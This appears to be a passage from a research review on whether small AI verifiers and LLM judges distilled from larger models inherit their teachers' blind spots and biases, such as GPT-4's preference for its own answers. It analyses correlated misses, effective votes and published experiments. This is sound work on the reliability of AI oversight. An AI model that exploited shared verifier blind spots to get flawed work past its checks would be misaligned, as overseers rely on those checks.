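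About half of the faults involved more than one program. One was a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom was not the explanation. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, and people working separately make the same mistakes there. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

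Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what varying difficulty implies. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, and using the definition of variance, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

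The first term on the right is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so the programs fail together more often than this unless every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart does not remove the variance, because it comes from differences in difficulty between inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

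P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

For verifiers, θ_A(x) is the teacher's chance of passing a wrong solution x, and θ_B(x) is the student's. The share of errors that both miss is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is positive if solutions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if the two have opposite weaknesses, and then fewer errors get past both than if they were independent with the same miss rates.

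Two unrelated verifiers can produce the same table of 100 wrong solutions if the same solutions are hard for both. Suppose that 50 of the solutions are easy and both verifiers catch them all. On the 50 hard ones, the first verifier misses 60% and the second misses 80%, independently of each other. The first then passes 30 solutions, the second passes 40, and both pass the same 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 24. All of these figures match the table, including the φ of 0.53.

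The score also depends on how many easy items the test contains. Adding 100 errors that both verifiers catch would raise φ from 0.53 to 0.63, even though the verifiers haven't changed. Comparing correlations from different benchmarks can therefore be misleading.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Phi is undefined for a program that never fails, which left 210 pairs to compare. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and 87 of the 121 paired programs from different agents. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed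 the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle containing them.

An item's difficulty depends on who or what is judging it. Geirhos and colleagues found that 16 image networks made very consistent errors with one another, whatever their design. On two of three kinds of altered image, the networks' consistency with people was close to zero, so the images that were hard for the networks were mostly not the ones that were hard for people. A proof that every language model wrongly accepts may likewise be hard only for language models, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

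### Comparing within error classes

One response to the problem of difficulty is to compare verifiers on one error class at a time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, split the covariance into two parts:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) P(B fails) + between-class covariance + within-class covariance.

The between-class part is positive when the two verifiers tend to have high miss rates in the same classes. The within-class part averages how strongly their misses coincide inside each class. In the example with easy and hard solutions, the excess of 0.12 is entirely between classes. Within the hard class, 48% of the errors are missed by both verifiers, as expected if their misses were independent.

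But comparing within classes can also hide an inherited blind spot. In the earlier example, the teacher misses a random 10% of the 900 errors in class A and 90% of the 100 errors in class B, while its student catches everything in A and nothing in B. Over all 1,000 errors, φ is about 0.62. Within either class the student's verdicts never vary, so the covariance is zero, even though the student learned its blind spot from the teacher. The within-class comparison shows whether the student copied individual misses, but not whether it inherited a weakness on the whole class, because that weakness is in the between-class part of the covariance, together with ordinary difficulty.

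Grouping items by difficulty instead of by type of error partly avoids this, provided that the measure of difficulty comes from a separate source. Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, and measured each question's difficulty by how much its 100 human labels disagreed. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among the questions within each of three difficulty groups, which preserves the judges' error rates in each group but removes any other link between their errors. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explained little of the correlation. This test can't detect questions that are easy for people but hard for all language models. Three groups are also coarse, though with ten, difficulty still explained only 13.5% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, twice the share it explained with three.

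### Adding a control verifier

A more direct test compares the student with a control, the same small model trained on an unrelated teacher's judgments of the same solutions. Suppose the control also passes 40 of the 100 wrong solutions:

| | Passes of the 30 errors the teacher passed | Passes of the 70 errors the teacher caught |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own student | 24 (80%) | 16 (23%) |
| Control with another teacher | 18 (60%) | 22 (31%) |

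The control repeats 60% of the misses instead of 40%, and shared difficulty, the common starting model and any similarity between the two teachers could all explain that increase. The student's further rise to 80% is the evidence for inheritance. If both teachers have the same blind spot, the control has probably learned it too, in which case the comparison understates how much the student inherited.

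The two small verifiers should have about the same overall miss rate, because a more lenient one repeats more of any model's misses. Researchers can match the rates by adjusting the threshold for a "correct" verdict. They also need to train each verifier several times, since two runs with the same teacher can differ by chance.

The test is sharper when it compares students on errors their teachers disagree about. If students inherit their teachers' blind spots, then when teacher T passes an error that teacher U catches, T's student will tend to pass it and U's student will tend to catch it. The pattern should reverse for errors that only U passes. General leniency in one student cannot produce both patterns. Agarwal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their particle classifiers.

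### Checking the gold labels

A few wrong gold labels can create a large correlation between verifiers. Suppose two verifiers each miss 5% of errors, independently, so φ should be 0. If 5 of the 100 solutions labelled "wrong" are actually correct and both verifiers rightly pass them, researchers would count five false shared misses, and φ would be about 0.49. The effect is largest for good verifiers, because false misses make up a larger share of their total.

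Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage in the specification that allowed two ways of computing an angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the experiment's rounding rule. Programs that used one of these methods counted as failing, though the specification did not clearly rule it out.

In the example of 100 solutions, an expert could recheck all 24 shared misses in a reasonable time. The expert should also check a sample of the rest, because if both verifiers reject a correct solution mislabelled "wrong", researchers will count a shared mistake as a shared success. Kohli's 100 labels per question help identify doubtful cases, but a majority vote doesn't prove an answer correct when the question is unclear.

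### Testing on real errors and planted ones

Planted errors come with reliable gold labels, because the researchers know what they changed. They also have no tie to the generator. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes using them to measure whether a verifier is especially blind to one generator's mistakes:

ρ = miss rate on the generator's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors.

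A ratio of 1 would indicate that the generator and verifier fail independently, and a higher ratio would indicate that they tend to fail together. Ghanem derives this ratio from the covariance formula by replacing one verifier's chance of missing an error with the generator's chance of making it, but does not measure the ratio.

Planted errors are often much easier to find than natural ones, as Chen and colleagues' results on unsupported claims suggest. A verifier that misses 40% of a generator's own errors and 10% of planted ones has a ratio of 4. If it also misses 35% of an unrelated generator's natural errors, most of that ratio reflects how easy the planted errors were. Dividing by the miss rate on the unrelated generator's errors instead gives 40/35, or about 1.1. This comparison needs similar tasks and a similar mix of errors, and experts have to label the natural errors.

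Planted errors remain useful for testing for types of error that are rare in natural output. For example, a student's miss rate on 200 planted gaps in proofs is more stable than its miss rate on the six that occur naturally in a test set. The natural errors are still needed to check that the planted ones are realistic.

### Counting effective votes

Correlation can also be turned into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel. If n judges have equally variable errors and an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, the variance of their average error is

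(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ̄),

where σ² is the variance for one judge. With k independent judges it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ̄).

With φ = 0.53, a teacher and student count as about 1.3 independent votes. Five judges with that average correlation count as 1.6, and adding more at the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.53, or about 1.9. Kohli's nine judges counted as 2.18 votes, or 2.16 in a second calculation that does not treat all pairs as equally correlated. The same formula can be applied to repeated verdicts from a single model.

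The size of the correlation matters more than its cause to a developer deciding whether to pay for another judge. If two judges both miss an error in a hard proof, the error remains, whether or not they inherited the weakness. The developer should therefore use the correlation measured on realistic items, without controlling for difficulty.

A single figure for effective votes averages over all errors, so it can hide a blind spot. The figure may be high because the judges differ on common errors, even if they all pass every error in some rare class. Within that class their verdicts do not vary, so φ is undefined and effective votes cannot be calculated. The joint miss rate can still be calculated for the class, and it shows the blind spot because it is 100%.

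## Do distilled judges repeat their teacher's errors when this is tested?

The closest controlled test with language models is in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained the same small judge twice, once on judgments by GPT-4 and once on judgments by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model from the same developer.

The student was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues took GPT-4's judgments from two public training sets, using 3,400 examples from AutoJ-pairwise and a random 2,000 from Preference Collection. Each example held a question, two answers, a critique and a verdict on which answer was better. They then had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs, so that only the teacher differed.

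Earlier studies had found that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, and both training sets contain answers that it wrote, so a student could learn to favour GPT-4's answers too. To test for this, Liu and colleagues used part of OffsetBias, a collection of answer pairs in which GPT-4 was prompted to write the worse answer. The prompts led it off topic, or asked for factual errors or incomplete answers. Other models wrote the better answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the better answer.

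| Training set | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1% | 53.8% | 31.4% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4% | 58.5% | 25.3% |

GPT-4's student did better than GPT-3.5's on MT-Bench and Arena-Human, two ordinary benchmarks that use people's choices as the gold labels, so it was not the weaker judge overall. But it did worse when the bad answer came from GPT-4. After training on AutoJ-pairwise, it preferred the bad answer in 82% of these pairs, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5's student.

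Random guessing would score 50% on OffsetBias, but every judge in the table scored far lower because the bad answers are written to look good. Mistral-7B scored 32.2% before any training as a judge, and training on GPT-4's judgments lowered its score further. Training it on GPT-3.5's judgments of AutoJ-pairwise also lowered the score, but by less, so only part of the fall is specific to GPT-4.

### Verdicts and critiques

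A student could pick up the bias from GPT-4's verdicts, its critiques or both. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only examples on which both teachers had given the same verdict, so the two students learned from identical verdicts but different critiques. GPT-4's student still did worse on OffsetBias, so the critiques alone can pass on the bias. It scored 18.0% against the other student's 23.0% when trained on AutoJ-pairwise, and 24.7% against 32.0% when trained on Preference Collection.

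The evidence about verdicts is weaker. Liu and colleagues write that the gap is smaller when the verdicts match, and conclude that both verdicts and critiques contribute. The gap shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points on AutoJ-pairwise, but it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on Preference Collection.

Even on AutoJ-pairwise, the gap shrank because GPT-3.5's student got worse, falling from 26.9% to 23.0%, while GPT-4's student hardly changed. Perhaps the discarded examples included cases where GPT-3.5 had rejected an answer that GPT-4 preferred, and these had kept the GPT-3.5 student's score higher. That would mean verdicts do matter, but a fall of four points could also be chance.

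Examples from the training data suggest how a teacher's preference can lead its student to miss errors. GPT-4's critiques praised features common in its own writing, such as extensive citations and deep reasoning. The student then praised vivid, knowledgeable answers and missed that they were off topic.

### Removing the suspected cause

If GPT-4's preferences cause these failures, removing those preferences from the training data should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with AGDe-Judge, a method that adds a second model, the assistant, to the training process. The assistant was GPT-3.5 in one version and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from another developer, in the other.

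The first stage removes doubtful verdicts. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4, and the researchers train a separate model on 1,000 pairs where the two agree, so that it assigns more probability to the preferred answers and less to the rejected ones. Let M₀ be that model before this training and M the model after it. Each example then receives a margin,

log [M(chosen) / M₀(chosen)] − log [M(rejected) / M₀(rejected)],

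where "chosen" is the answer the example's verdict favours. A large margin means that what the model learned from the agreed pairs supports the verdict. The researchers keep only examples whose margin is above a threshold.

In the second stage, the assistant lists severe flaws in both answers and rewrites the original critique to take them into account. The third stage trains the student on the result. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant and AutoJ-pairwise as the training set, the OffsetBias scores were:

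| What the student learned from | OffsetBias |
|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5's judgments | 26.9% |
| GPT-4's judgments | 18.2% |
| Both, mixed without changes | 19.4% |
| GPT-4's judgments, filtered by margin | 20.7% |
| AGDe-Judge without rewritten critiques | 27.4% |
| AGDe-Judge without the verdict filter | 33.5% |
| Full AGDe-Judge | 39.1% |

The full method scored more than twice as high as GPT-4's student. It also beat that student on five of six ordinary benchmarks, with either assistant. Rewriting the critiques helped more than filtering the verdicts, which fits the matched-verdict experiment.

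This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the size of the gain suggests. Removing GPT-4's influence should only bring the student back to roughly the level of a judge that never had it. AGDe-Judge scored higher than both the untrained model and GPT-3.5's student, so something else must also have helped. That was probably the instruction to look for severe flaws, which could help a judge trained by any teacher. When the assistant only rephrased GPT-4's critiques, the score was 32.0%, about the same as the untrained model's.

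A simpler comparison gives better evidence about the cause. A student trained only on Qwen's judgments scored 36.0%, twice the score of GPT-4's student and close to the 37.3% scored by AGDe-Judge with Qwen as the assistant. Changing the teacher was therefore enough to remove most of the problem. The gap between the Qwen and GPT-4 students is also much larger than the gap between the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 students. GPT-3.5 may share some of GPT-4's preferences, and if so, the main experiment understates how much the student inherited.

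The results also depend heavily on the threshold in the first stage. AGDe-Judge scored 27.7% with a threshold of 0, 39.1% with 5 and 23.9% with 10. Liu and colleagues explain that a low threshold leaves biased verdicts in the data and a high one leaves too few examples. But this doesn't explain why the version with no filter scored 33.5%, well above the version with a threshold of 0. This may be because scores vary by several points from one training run to the next. The main experiment reports only one score per judge, with gaps of 5 to 9 points, so the best evidence that its result is real is that GPT-4's student did worse in all four comparisons.

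### What the test leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that a student can pick up a harmful preference from its teacher. It does not demonstrate an inherited blind spot, mainly because the comparison omits GPT-4's own verdicts on the OffsetBias pairs, which are needed to count how many of the student's misses GPT-4 shares. GPT-4 might catch many of these flaws, while its student learned only that long, well-informed answers tend to win.

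There was also no reverse test on OffsetBias, with bad answers written by GPT-3.5. If GPT-4's student did worse on those too, it would have learned a general weakness for polished writing. If GPT-3.5's student did worse, each student would seem to favour its own teacher's answers, and a developer could then avoid much of the harm by not using the student to check its teacher's work. Either way, the student would have learned the weakness from its teacher.

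GPT-4's answers may often deserve to win, so a second test by Liu and colleagues compares the judge's choices with people's. It uses MT-Bench pairs in which one answer is from GPT-4. The judge chose GPT-4's answer more often than people did, and AGDe-Judge reduced this difference.

It is also unclear which flaws the student missed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors from biases. A judge makes a judgment error when it misses a wrong answer, such as 7 for the square root of 36. It shows a bias when something irrelevant, such as length or a confident tone, changes its verdict. A low score on OffsetBias could reflect either, and Liu and colleagues give one total for factual errors, omissions and off-topic answers.

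The experiment also used only one student, and its models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B) are several generations behind current ones. Liu and colleagues list other teachers, such as Claude and DeepSeek models, as an open question. A newer teacher might favour its own answers less, or might have preferences that are harder to spot.

### Published judges with the same teacher

If students took their biases mainly from their teacher, judges trained by GPT-4 should have similar biases. Zhou and colleagues tested three such judges, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, by adding an irrelevant feature to answer pairs, usually to the worse answer. After the edits, 31.6%, 38.5% and 42.4% of the three judges' correct verdicts became wrong, compared with between 10.2% and 35.2% for seven general models prompted to act as judges.

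The three judges' weaknesses differed a lot, even though they shared a teacher. For example, a more confident tone in the worse answer overturned 26.3% of JudgeLM's correct verdicts, 45.5% of Auto-J's and 68.4% of Prometheus's. However, their base models, sizes and training examples also differ, and JudgeLM was right on only 53.4% of the unedited pairs, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 was not tested, so the results don't show which of these weaknesses it shares.

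Other results make specialised training look better. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they started from. On one measure, five of the six contradicted themselves 21% to 35% less often after training when the two answers swapped places. The sixth, the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, contradicted itself 10% more often. Feng and colleagues attribute this to biases in its training data but did not test that explanation.

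Better consistency does not count against inheritance, because a judge that accepts every error of some kind is perfectly consistent on that kind.

### When a program can count the errors

Two studies outside verification give cleaner measurements, because a program could check each output for specific errors. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows instructions about playing style. Its training data required written descriptions of about 30 million players' games. A large model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote about 3 million sets of descriptions, and a 1-billion-parameter student trained on these wrote the rest. A program compared each description with facts measured from the board, such as whether the player had sacrificed a piece.

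About 4.7% of the descriptions by the teacher, Gemma, contradicted the board, as did 4.5% of the student's. In an earlier comparison, the rates for six students of different sizes and designs ranged from 4.0% to 5.5%. The developers had also tried adding descriptions from a second teacher, Apertus, which often invented sacrifices and contradicted the board about 17% of the time. Students trained on both teachers' descriptions had rates of 14% to 19%, compared with 4% to 5% for students trained only on Gemma's, and some copied the invented sacrifices. The errors followed the training data, though similar rates do not prove that teacher and student erred on the same games.

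Filtering removed most of these errors. When the developers discarded every set with a contradiction, about a fifth of the total, the student's rate of these errors fell to 0.5%. But the same program filtered the training data and measured the result, and it recognises only five kinds of false claim. Applying the same filter to Apertus's descriptions brought no measurable improvement in accuracy, because other invented events passed the filter. Similarly, a developer who filters a teacher's critiques with an automatic check can remove only the misses that the check detects.

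The training method also affects which errors pass to the student. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models score eight items, such as product reviews, and return the scores as a list. They trained several teachers to stop after the seventh item in about 20% of their answers. The students almost never made this error at first, but after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, they made it about as often as the teacher did, to within three percentage points in every case.

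That fits the earlier calculation, as does the effect of always taking the most likely output. This setting made the teachers' lists complete, and in the Qwen3 experiments it also hid the students' inherited error. A developer who tests a judge this way but samples its verdicts in use may therefore miss errors the judge learned from its teacher.

Li, Jiang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). With a training objective called forward KL, the students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 points in 42 training steps. With another, reverse KL, it rose by less than 0.05 points. Let p be the student's probability of making the error and q the teacher's. In a simplified model, each step changes the student's log-odds of making the error in proportion to

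- q − p under forward KL
- p(1 − p)[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))] under reverse KL.

If q is 0.2 and p is 0.0007, the first expression is about 50 times as large as the second. The factor p makes reverse KL slow to teach errors that the student rarely makes. Reverse KL delayed these errors more than it prevented them, since three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error when trained five times as long. If a Qwen3 student already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its answers, reverse KL raised that rate to at least half the teacher's within 42 steps.

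Reverse KL is therefore unlikely to protect a small verifier from its teacher's misses, because small verifiers already accept flawed work often and p starts far from zero. However, the experiment was about incomplete lists and did not test whether a student learned to accept a mistake.

### Weak and missing effects

Some experiments that swap one teacher for another show little inheritance of the teacher's errors. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, studied small networks that identify web services from encrypted internet traffic. Abbasi trained the same kind of student from two equally accurate teachers, one a group of five networks and the other a single wider network. Abbasi registered ten predictions before computing the main results. The data supported two, went against three and gave no support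 to the other five.

One of the successful predictions was that students' scores on unfamiliar traffic would move towards their own teacher's scores, compared with those of a student trained without a teacher. But this happened only when Abbasi softened the teacher's probabilities, which makes the less likely answers more visible to the student. At the setting that gave the best accuracy, the students learned nothing specific to their teacher. The teacher was about 96% accurate and usually almost certain, so its probabilities were nearly the same as the true labels.

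The other successful prediction involved a planted shortcut, a feature that revealed the answer in training but would not in practice. A teacher that relied on it passed its overconfidence to a student that was never given the feature. Students' reliance on the shortcut itself depended on their size, and distillation did not increase it.

In the particle-physics experiment, Agarwal and colleagues sorted sprays from top quarks into ten groups by how much probability the teacher gave to the right answer. Distillation brought students closer to the truth in almost every group, but not in the lowest, where the teacher got about half the sprays wrong. In that group, the undistilled student did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes, as we would expect if students inherit their teacher's blind spots.

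Both experiments may understate how often distilled verifiers repeat their teacher's errors, because the students also learned from true labels. These made up 30% of the training objective for Agarwal and colleagues and 10% for Abbasi. A verifier that learns only from a teacher's critiques has no true labels to correct the teacher's mistakes. However, most such verifiers are trained only on the teacher's text and not its probabilities, so they can't be affected through the probabilities, as Abbasi's students were.

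None of these studies gave a teacher and its student verifier the same flawed outputs and counted the misses they shared in each error class. Chen and colleagues didn't do this for their detectors of unsupported claims, and neither did Gandhi and colleagues for their coding critic. *Cliff* (2026), which presents a method that rewards mathematical reasoning up to the first mistake, reports that its teacher judge rarely rejected correct solutions but missed errors in about 10% of cases. This overall rate doesn't show whether a student would miss the same errors. None of these studies tested safety classifiers, the models that screen requests and replies for harmful content.

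## Which misses come from the student's small size?

A student can miss an error for reasons unrelated to its teacher's verdicts. In the flawed olympiad proof, for example, a later lemma relies on a stronger claim than the early lemma established. A small verifier may be unable to keep track of both lemmas and compare them, or it may compare them only when prompted to. It may also have trained on school exercises and do badly on unfamiliar olympiad proofs. Depending on the cause, the developer needs a larger student, a better prompt or different training data, and a new teacher would change little.

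A student's small size almost certainly causes some of its misses. Rajput and colleagues found that weaker verifiers accepted more of the same generator's wrong answers, even though none of the verifiers was distilled from another. It is harder to say how many of a distilled verifier's misses are due to size.

### Coding critics that agree with their teacher

Gandhi and colleagues distilled critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters from Claude Opus 4.6. The students and teacher agreed on error categories with an F1 of 0.74, but their advice to the coding agent differed much more. The researchers sampled 132 critiques and had a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the advice, because Opus might have favoured its own. DeepSeek rated 67% of the teacher's critiques as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's critiques pointed in the right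 direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

This looks like a limit of size, and one comparison supports that. After the same training, all six coding agents solved more tasks with the 8-billion-parameter critic than with the 4-billion one, by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points. But after a second round of training, which only the smaller critic received, four of the six agents did better with it than with the larger one. So part of the gap came from the training method rather than the number of parameters.

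That second round also gave the teacher more influence, since Opus chose the best and worst of the student's critiques. If Opus overlooks an error, it may prefer a critique that overlooks it too. So the student could become a better critic and still have its teacher's blind spots.

The agreement score can't settle the matter. Let b be the number of errors that both models flag, t the number that only the teacher flags and s the number that only the student flags. Then

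F1 = 2b / (2b + t + s).

F1 between the teacher's and student's flags leaves out errors that neither model flags, so it does not measure how many of the teacher's misses the student shares. Suppose each model raises 100 flags, 74 of them in common, and the teacher overlooks 26 real errors. F1 is 0.74 whether the student's other 26 flags are exactly those errors, so that it shares none of the teacher's misses, or are all false alarms, so that it shares all of them.

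The teacher's prompt is another possible source of misses. Gandhi and colleagues told Opus to be conservative and to report that the agent was on track unless it saw clear evidence of a problem, because needless criticism can send an agent round in circles. A teacher that follows this instruction will leave out some errors it could have reported, and the student then trains on those omissions. The researchers also cut the oldest parts of long records to fit them into the student's input but kept the teacher's critique whole, so some students may have trained on critiques of errors they could not see.

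Before distillation, the 8-billion-parameter model had a severe weakness of its own. It labelled 330 of the 354 errors it flagged as "verification failures" and told the agent to run a test, sometimes one that did not exist. After distillation, it also recognised needless repetition and poor choice of tools. In this case the teacher widened the range of errors that the small model reported, though it may also have added blind spots.

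### Errors that a different prompt exposes

Naik and colleagues studied general-purpose models checking olympiad-level proofs, without any distillation. Their results show what verifiers can miss before a teacher has trained them to judge.

GPT-OSS-120B invented missing justifications. In a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way, it also repeated the faulty step word for word and approved it. Naik and colleagues report both patterns in all the models they tested, including the two frontier models. So a distilled critic that explains a gap away may not have learned to do so from its teacher's critiques, although those critiques could strengthen the tendency.

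Many of these misses disappeared under the 12 prompts that the researchers found with the help of a coding agent, Claude Code. One prompt asks for the premises of every step. Another tells the model to repair the proof and mark it wrong if it needed repairs, which puts the model's habit of filling gaps to good use. The search used GPT-OSS-120B, but the researchers then tried the same prompts on two smaller models:

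| Model | Flawed proofs flagged by at least one prompt | Share of those where the stated error matched the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 137 of 140 | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 90 of 140 | 84.6% |

The smaller of the two models found more errors, so parameter count cannot explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same family as the model used in the search, so prompts that suit that model may also suit GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5 Mini produced the annotations using a correct proof and a marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of them by hand.

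These counts overstate how well prompting works, because they include every flawed proof that any of the 12 prompts exposed. The strictest single prompt found only 108 of the 140 errors with GPT-OSS-120B. Some prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3%. If each of 12 prompts wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, about 72% of correct proofs would fail at least one prompt.

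Naik and colleagues built a more balanced verifier, which makes 12 calls to a model using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls approve it. With it, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in one benchmark, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 on its high setting accepted 5%. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, as did merging all the instructions into one long prompt. Better prompting closed much of the gap between small and frontier models, but not all of it.

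Prompts may help less with models of the size developers usually distil. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Telling them to verify each step, or to criticise and correct their own reasoning, made the reasoning slightly worse in 78% of conditions, with an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. Supplying the relevant facts improved it by 0.41 standard deviations, which suggests that some errors came from missing knowledge.

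Advani's models were checking their own work, the added instructions were one sentence long, and other language models scored the results. Still, the contrast with the proof study is a reason not to assume that a 7-billion-parameter student already has the ability and only needs the right prompt.

### JudgeLM on unfamiliar inputs

A small change in input can affect how often a student agrees with its teacher. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM on GPT-4's judgments of paired answers, without reference answers. It agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time on similar inputs, but only 73.1% of the time when a reference answer was added, even though a reference should make judging easier. It also became more likely to favour whichever answer came first. Training on a mixture of both formats raised agreement to 80.4% when a reference was present. The teacher and the student's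 size stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

An early comparison seemed to show that a student lacked its teacher's leniency. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had JudgeLM-7B, GPT-4 and other judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges were given reference answers, and people supplied the gold labels.

Thakur and colleagues measured leniency by assuming that a judge gives the right verdict with probability c and otherwise guesses, passing the answer with probability ℓ. They estimated ℓ at 0.19 for JudgeLM and 0.69 for GPT-4. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that JudgeLM was far stricter than GPT-4 when guessing, so it had not inherited GPT-4's leniency.

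But the scores that the judges gave point the other way. If a share r of the answers is right, a judge that fits the assumption passes a share

rc + (1 − c)ℓ.

On average, people marked about 70% of the answers as right, and JudgeLM's estimated c was 0.68. With ℓ = 0.19, JudgeLM should have passed about 54% of the answers. It actually passed 75%, which would require an ℓ of about 0.85. The same calculation predicts 70% for GPT-4, which actually passed 69%. JudgeLM also passed more answers than GPT-4 did for eight of the nine models. The 0.19 is probably a mistake, and JudgeLM was probably more lenient than GPT-4.

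The pass rates themselves are more informative:

| Judge | Average share of answers passed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 69% |
| People | 70% |

JudgeLM is more lenient than GPT-4 but less lenient than two general models of its own size. That would make sense if small models tend to be lenient and distillation partly corrects this, but the comparison is loose. JudgeLM was not built from either general model. The GPT-4 in the test was an April 2024 version, later than JudgeLM's teacher. JudgeLM had also trained mainly to score pairs of answers, so marking single answers with one word was unfamiliar.

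### Small students may copy less

Size affects both how well a student judges and how closely it imitates its teacher. When Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM, the 33-billion-parameter version agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs after only 3,500 examples, while the 7-billion version reached 83.7% after 100,000. Some of that agreement comes from both judges being right, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the student copied. But a student that cannot follow its teacher's subtler verdicts will probably also fail to reproduce its subtler mistakes.

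In the particle-physics experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, distillation usually brought a student's predictions much closer to its teacher's. It had no such effect on a Transformer (a standard network design) with only about 1,200 parameters, which gained no accuracy from any teacher. Another design with about 1,800 parameters still moved slightly towards its teacher and improved. Very small students can therefore be too limited to inherit anything, and whether this happens depends on the design as well as the size.

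If language models behave similarly, a larger student would miss fewer errors overall but might share more of its teacher's blind spots. A developer who replaced a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter one could see a lower error rate without catching many more of the errors that the teacher misses.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Separating these causes requires changing one at a time. Suppose researchers take two teachers, T and U, and a small and a large base model from each of two families, A and B. Training all four base models on each teacher's judgments gives eight students, and training them on gold labels gives four controls. All twelve see the same outputs during training, so their training data differs only in the judgments.

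The researchers first give both teachers a set of errors with gold labels and look for a class that T usually passes and U usually catches. They then measure how often each student accepts new errors from that class. The errors need to be new because a class chosen for T's bad results on a small sample will partly reflect bad luck. The table gives the false acceptance rate that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause:

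| Judgments from | Base model | T's blind spot passed on | Student too small | Base model A has the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | A, small | High | High | High |
| T | A, large | High | Low | High |
| T | B, small | High | High | Low |
| T | B, large | High | Low | Low |
| U | A, small | Low | High | High |
| U | A, large | Low | Low | High |
| U | B, small | Low | High | Low |
| U | B, large | Low | Low | Low |
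| Gold labels | A, small | Low | High | High |
| Gold labels | A, large | Low | Low | High |
| Gold labels | B, small | Low | High | Low |
| Gold labels | B, large | Low | Low | Low |

The first row alone would not distinguish between the three explanations, since all of them predict the same result. Most published evaluations of a distilled verifier report something like this row, with one teacher and one base model.

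Real results would mix the causes, so the differences between rows matter more than any single rate. Suppose T's small and large students accept 60% and 75% of the errors, while U's accept 50% and 15%. Changing the teacher then shifts the rate by 10 points for small students and 60 for large ones. Small size would explain why U's small student accepts more errors than U's large one, but it could not explain why T's large student accepts more than T's small one. The increase for T would be strong evidence that the larger student had copied T more faithfully.

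If students inherit blind spots, U's students should do worse than T's on errors that U misses and T catches. On errors that both teachers catch reliably, any remaining misses must come from the students or from how well the training worked. When both teachers miss a class of errors, comparing their students doesn't help, and only the controls can show whether the small models could have learned to catch those errors.

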